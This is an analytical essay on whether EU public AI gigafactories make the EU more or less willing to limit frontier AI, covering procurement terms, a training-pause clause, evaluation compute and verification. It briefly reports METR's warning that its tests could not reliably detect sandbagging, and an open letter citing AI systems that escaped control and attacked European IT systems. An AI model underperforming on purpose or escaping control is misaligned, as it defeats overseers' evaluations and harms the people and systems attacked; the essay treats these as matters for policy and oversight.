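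The evidence from member states is suggestive but very thin. IAPP reports that Poland raised the idea of pausing the AI Act at a meeting of ministers on 5 June 2025 and that Czechia wanted a delay of at least two years. Both later signed the gigafactory procurement agreement. But 18 of the 27 member states signed it, so two countries picked at random would both be signatories about 44% of the time (18/27 × 17/26).

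The countries outside the agreement do not form a clear group either. Malta asked for more time to examine the Omnibus proposals, which fits the prediction. Cyprus, also outside the agreement, led the negotiations on the AI Omnibus and praised it for making Europe more competitive.

France, Germany and Italy, which have all signed the procurement agreement, already opposed much milder rules in 2023. If they oppose a cap on frontier training in 2027, that alone will not show that investing in gigafactories changed their position. A fair test of this prediction would compare how much each government's position had moved since 2023, with particular attention to countries that had no AI company to defend then.

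Officials' public reasons are also limited evidence, because a minister who opposed a safety rule to protect a data centre would be unlikely to say so. But officials openly gave competitiveness as a reason for the Omnibus, so they could have mentioned the needs of the gigafactories without much embarrassment.

These results count against the claim that the investment led the EU to weaken its existing frontier rules. They provide much less evidence about whether it kept the EU from proposing new limits. After the Hugging Face hack, von der Leyen supported a voluntary slowdown and did not ask for a binding one. Concern for the gigafactories could have contributed to that choice, but so could Trump's opposition to global rules and the EU's lack of power over training in the United States. Separating these explanations would require the Commission's internal papers from the summer of 2026, or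 a proposal for a binding limit on which the 27 governments had to take a position.

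## The argument that public computing power helps the EU back limits

Public compute could also make the EU more willing to limit frontier AI. A limit might give Europe time to catch up, the gigafactory contracts could include safety conditions, and public bodies could use the machines to test models. So far the EU has made little use of these options. The gigafactory terms that EuroHPC presented in June 2026 include no safety tests for customers and reserve no computing time for the AI Office.

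### Whether a region that is behind gains from a limit

The EU is behind American companies in frontier AI, so it has a reason to want them to slow down. This would lead it to support limits if they slowed American companies more than European ones, and if European governments cared more about narrowing the gap than about how fast AI improves overall. New computing centres would strengthen the argument, because without them Europe could not use the extra time to catch up.

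Suppose the leading American developer trains with 10^27 FLOP and the best European one with 10^26, and both quadruple their compute every year. Without a limit, the European company always has a tenth of the leader's compute and stays about 20 months behind. If governments cap training at 10^27 FLOP, it reaches the cap in those 20 months. Other kinds of limit would not help it:

| Limit | Leader after a year | European company after a year | Gap |
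|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | Tenfold |
| Cap of 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5-fold |
| Nobody may more than double their compute in a year | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 | Tenfold |
| No new training above 10^26 FLOP | Keeps its 10^27 model | 10^26 | Tenfold |

So a limit can preserve Europe's disadvantage as easily as reduce it. Under the cap of 10^27 FLOP, the leader would keep its customers and income, and could still improve its models with better algorithms. European hospitals and factories that use American models would also have to wait longer for better ones.

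Governments have not behaved consistently enough to confirm or refute the argument. China is behind the United States in AI, and Xi has called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejects global rules, which fits the argument. But France, Germany and Italy were also behind when they opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023. Those rules would have applied to Mistral as well as to its American rivals.

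Each new site may also strengthen the EU's wish to catch up. In its April 2025 action plan, the European Commission described the EU as "committed and determined to become a global leader" in AI. Every gigafactory would add owners, lenders and local politicians who expect growth, and some of them would see a cap as a threat even if it hurt American companies more.

### The envoy's 12 to 18 months

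Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, is a useful test case because he thinks Europe is running out of time. He is a Dane who once co-led the software company SAP and now chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, one of the five German companies that discussed a joint gigafactory bid in 2025. The envoy role is unpaid and lasts until 31 March 2027. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* says he would suspend his board roles at Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai for that period.

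Snabe delivered his blueprint on 30 November 2026, four months early, because AI was advancing so quickly. In the passage quoted in B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), the blueprint gives Europe about 12 to 18 months to create momentum and direction if it wants to be among the leaders in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. The Euronews headline made the broader claim that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China.

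He does not expect Europe to win the race for the best models. The blueprint counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe (including the UK), according to 观察者网's *追赶中美只剩12至18个月？* (2026). The Chinese news site also reports that Snabe does not want Europe to compete directly in every field.

Snabe's recommendations, as described by B.T. and in EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), would mostly speed Europe up. They include simpler rules, a European chip design house, home-grown language and industrial models, and raising Europe's share of the world's AI compute from under 5% to 15% by 2030. If being behind made people favor limits, Snabe might have suggested slowing the leaders down instead.

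A slowdown would make that last target much easier to reach. If global capacity doubled every year for four years, Europe would need about 48 times its present capacity to triple its share (3 × 2^4). If a limit on frontier training cut demand for chips enough to slow that growth to 50% a year, Europe would need only about 15 times its present capacity (3 × 1.5^4). A target set as a share of global capacity therefore gives Europe a reason to welcome slower growth elsewhere, but neither account of the blueprint reports that Snabe made this argument.

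Snabe also wants AI models to be certified, but this would more likely help products reach the market than limit them. EUbusiness lists certification among the measures to accelerate progress, and Euronews reports that he wants it to be faster. Certification could be a binding limit if models had to be certified before release.

Snabe's blueprint is modest evidence against the argument. He sees Europe as far behind but does not seem to regard a limit as an opportunity. However, the Commission asked him about industry, not frontier safety, and a cap on the largest training runs would hardly affect his plans for preventive healthcare or precision farming. The Commission has so far promised only to review his recommendations.

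### Which conditions the gigafactory terms contain

As a public buyer, EuroHPC could set safety conditions in its contracts with the gigafactories that go beyond what the law requires. Governments that saw these conditions work might then be more willing to make them law. But the consortia would have to accept the conditions and apply them to the customers who train the largest models.

The terms that EuroHPC JU presented in June cover security in some detail and AI safety hardly at all:

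| Possible condition | What the June terms say |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers | Users must come from like-minded countries and pass security screening; EuroHPC must approve access from high-risk countries |
| Protection of sensitive work | Critical applications need enhanced security |
| Compliance with the AI Act | The terms do not name the Act, but EU law governs the contract |
| Safety tests during training | No requirement |
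| Records of large training runs | No requirement |
| Power to pause a run | No requirement |

These terms were preliminary, and the final contracts could add to them. When the call opened, the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform said that AI developed in the gigafactories would follow EU standards on safety, security and ethics. This statement of intent does not specify what customers would have to do or who would check.

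Some terms relate to safety but do not require it. Evaluators will consider a site's "trustworthiness" as part of its quality of service. Bidders can also offer compliance audits and guardrails for AI systems to public users, who may choose whether to use them.

The missing reference to the AI Act matters less than it may seem, because the Act applies to a company that sells a model in Europe regardless of its contract. A contract would add the most where the Act probably does not apply, for example when a company trains a model in a gigafactory but never releases it in the EU.

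American cloud companies would be only partly covered, because they may run their part of a site themselves. The site's operator would check who was using Amazon's or Microsoft's part, but would have no stated duty to find out what was being trained there.

EuroHPC could not easily object that such conditions are too intrusive, because consortia that buy American chips must already comply with US restrictions on how the chips are used. A gigafactory operator will therefore need a way to control what customers do with its chips, and the EU could use the same controls to enforce its own safety rules.

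### A clause that pauses a training run

The contract with a large gigafactory could say: "No customer may train a model beyond 10^26 FLOP at this site until an approved independent evaluator confirms that the model meets the agreed safety criteria. Compute used on the same model elsewhere counts towards the total."

A customer rents 50,000 H100 equivalents for a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At the 40% efficiency used earlier, it reaches the limit after 58 days:

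50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

The whole training run would take 174 days. On day 58, the customer saves the model and stops training. If the evaluator is satisfied, the customer resumes from the saved copy and loses only time.

If an H100 costs €2 an hour, pausing the run for a two-week review would leave about €34 million of computing capacity idle. But the customer could submit a copy of the model for testing when it reaches 80% of the limit, on day 46. The same review would then stop the run for just over two days and cost about €6 million.

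The operator can count chip-hours fairly easily. At 40% efficiency, 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 69 million H100-hours. The operator would find it harder to tell whether several jobs belong to one model, especially in a part of the site run by an American cloud company. The customer would have to declare every large run, and the operator would compare the declaration with its records of which chips had worked together and for how long.

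Several bodies could have a role in enforcing the clause:

- The gigafactory consortium would have to put the same condition in its contracts with customers, because a customer does not sign EuroHPC's contract. It could then stop the job, but it would lose income by doing so.
- EuroHPC, which acts for both the EU and the governments that pay, could hold the consortium to the clause through penalties or termination if the contract provided for them. The General Court of the EU would decide disputes, with appeals to the Court of Justice.
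- The AI Office could advise on the safety criteria, but it would not be a party to the contract. It could use only its own powers under the AI Act.

Withholding public payments would be a weak penalty. At full size, the EU and the host government would pay a large site at most about €100 million a quarter. This one customer would pay almost €220 million, so a consortium might prefer to lose the public money. The clause would need a larger penalty, or a right for EuroHPC to terminate the contract.

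Even if the clause is well enforced, a company that dislikes the pause could train in Texas or in a private data centre in Sweden. The gigafactory would then lose a customer without making anyone safer. Bidders would point this out, and EuroHPC needs enough of them to fill seven places. So although the EU could put such a clause in the contract, the need to make the sites profitable gives it a reason not to.

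The EU could more easily attach the clause to the computing time it buys, some of which may go free to European projects that build open frontier models. A project that pays nothing is less likely to leave because of a two-day pause. There is also more reason to test an open model before release. As the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* explains, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and users can easily remove the safeguards.

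### Public compute for testing models

Evaluators need computers to run the models they test and experts to interpret the results. If the EU had both, it could find out for itself whether a model was dangerous. Governments might then be more willing to stop a developer based on their own evidence than on a rival company's warning.

In its guidance, EuroHPC JU does not reserve any computing time for the AI Office or for safety research, and it lets each government decide how to use its own share. The AI Office might qualify for free time because the regulation includes public bodies among the users, and a government could give some of its time to a national safety institute, but neither is guaranteed time when the machines are busy.

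Testing a large model takes little computing power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold the model and 16 would leave some working space. Running 100 copies, for instance to test how well they work as a team of hackers, would take 1,600 chips. At €2 per chip per hour, a month of testing would cost about €2.3 million, or 6% of what the EU plans to spend each year on the first phase of one large site.

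The AI Office would not need a gigafactory for ordinary evaluations, since JUPITER alone has about 24,000 suitable processors. Some safety research needs more computing power, particularly if scientists train many versions of a model to see how a dangerous behavior develops. But the EU could have reserved enough capacity at its AI factories for ordinary evaluations before it planned any gigafactories.

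A better objection is that evaluators lack access to the models more than they lack chips. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's o3 with limited information about it. METR warned that its test could not reliably detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Outside evaluators usually send questions to a model over the internet and see only its answers, so more public compute would not help them look inside it.

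The AI Office is in a better position because it can demand access to a model's weights. Compute then becomes useful because evaluators need it to run the weights. But a shared site with hundreds of customers would be a poor place to keep the weights of a model that can attack power grids. The Office would need either a separate, well-protected system or to work on the developer's own machines and trust that the machines had not been altered.

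### What the open letter asks the European Council to do

Three safety organisations made the clearest recent call for public verification in a November 2026 open letter to the European Council. According to Uuk, the signatories believe that systemic risk changed dramatically that year. They point to the ability of the newest models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and to incidents in which AI systems escaped control and attacked European IT systems.

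The letter wants the EU to verify companies' claims about both compute use and test results, and compute is the easier to check. Suppose a company says it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the AI Act's threshold. The data centre's records show that it used 10,000 H100s for 40 days:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 40 × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is well above the threshold. The company might answer that much of the work was failed experiments, which do not count, so officials would also need its training logs. To check a test result, they would have to rerun the test on the same version of the model, with the same tools and the same computing time per task.

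Gigafactories could help with the first kind of check, because the EU could require their operators to keep records. But those records would cover only training in Europe. Most frontier training runs take place in the United States, where the EU would still depend on the developer's documents or on help from the American authorities.

The signatories argue that verification, along with full enforcement and Canada's proposed board, would benefit European companies. According to Uuk, they want to make existing promises checkable, and do not ask for a cap on training or reserved time at the gigafactories. Most binding limits would require such checks, but the checks would not commit the EU to any limits.

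### More weight in negotiations, or more to lose

In June 2026 the US administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users outside the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called this a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Europe may hesitate to press Washington for limits if it fears losing access to the best models, so reducing its dependence on US models could make it more willing to do so.

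Computing centres only partly reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. A gigafactory cannot replace Mythos unless someone in Europe has a comparable model to run there, and the gigafactory itself would depend on American chips. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of independent experts with a council convened by the economist Monika Schnitzer, covers both building frontier AI in Europe and securing access to foreign models, but focuses on access because building is so expensive. The strategy's estimate for a serious attempt to catch up is about €800 billion over the first three years, according to Nič (2026) in *Evropa a špičková AI*. That is almost 27 times the €30 billion planned for all seven gigafactories.

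The strategy still aims for 15% of global AI compute by 2030, the same share as Snabe's blueprint, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* (2026). Testimony published by RAND gives the EU a reason to want computing centres even if it doesn't expect to win the AI race. It recommends "strategic indispensability", which means building infrastructure that others need so that the EU can negotiate continued access to compute and frontier models.

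The EU could use the same position to negotiate limits. If American companies relied on European sites, the EU could refuse to host training runs that broke an agreed safety rule. But it would have to be ready to lose those customers, and the more a site depended on them, the more its owners would lobby against refusing them. The EU might also have to choose between demanding access to the newest American models and demanding a limit on training them, since it could hardly demand both in return for the same computing capacity.

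Expertise can bring influence without this problem. The Centre for Future Generations recommends investing in basic safety science because technical credibility requires real research capability and gives Europe more say in global standards. The UK has a government testing institute but no company to rival OpenAI or Anthropic, and von der Leyen already wants it as a partner in evaluating models. Hiring more evaluators would probably give the EU more of this kind of influence than building another gigafactory.
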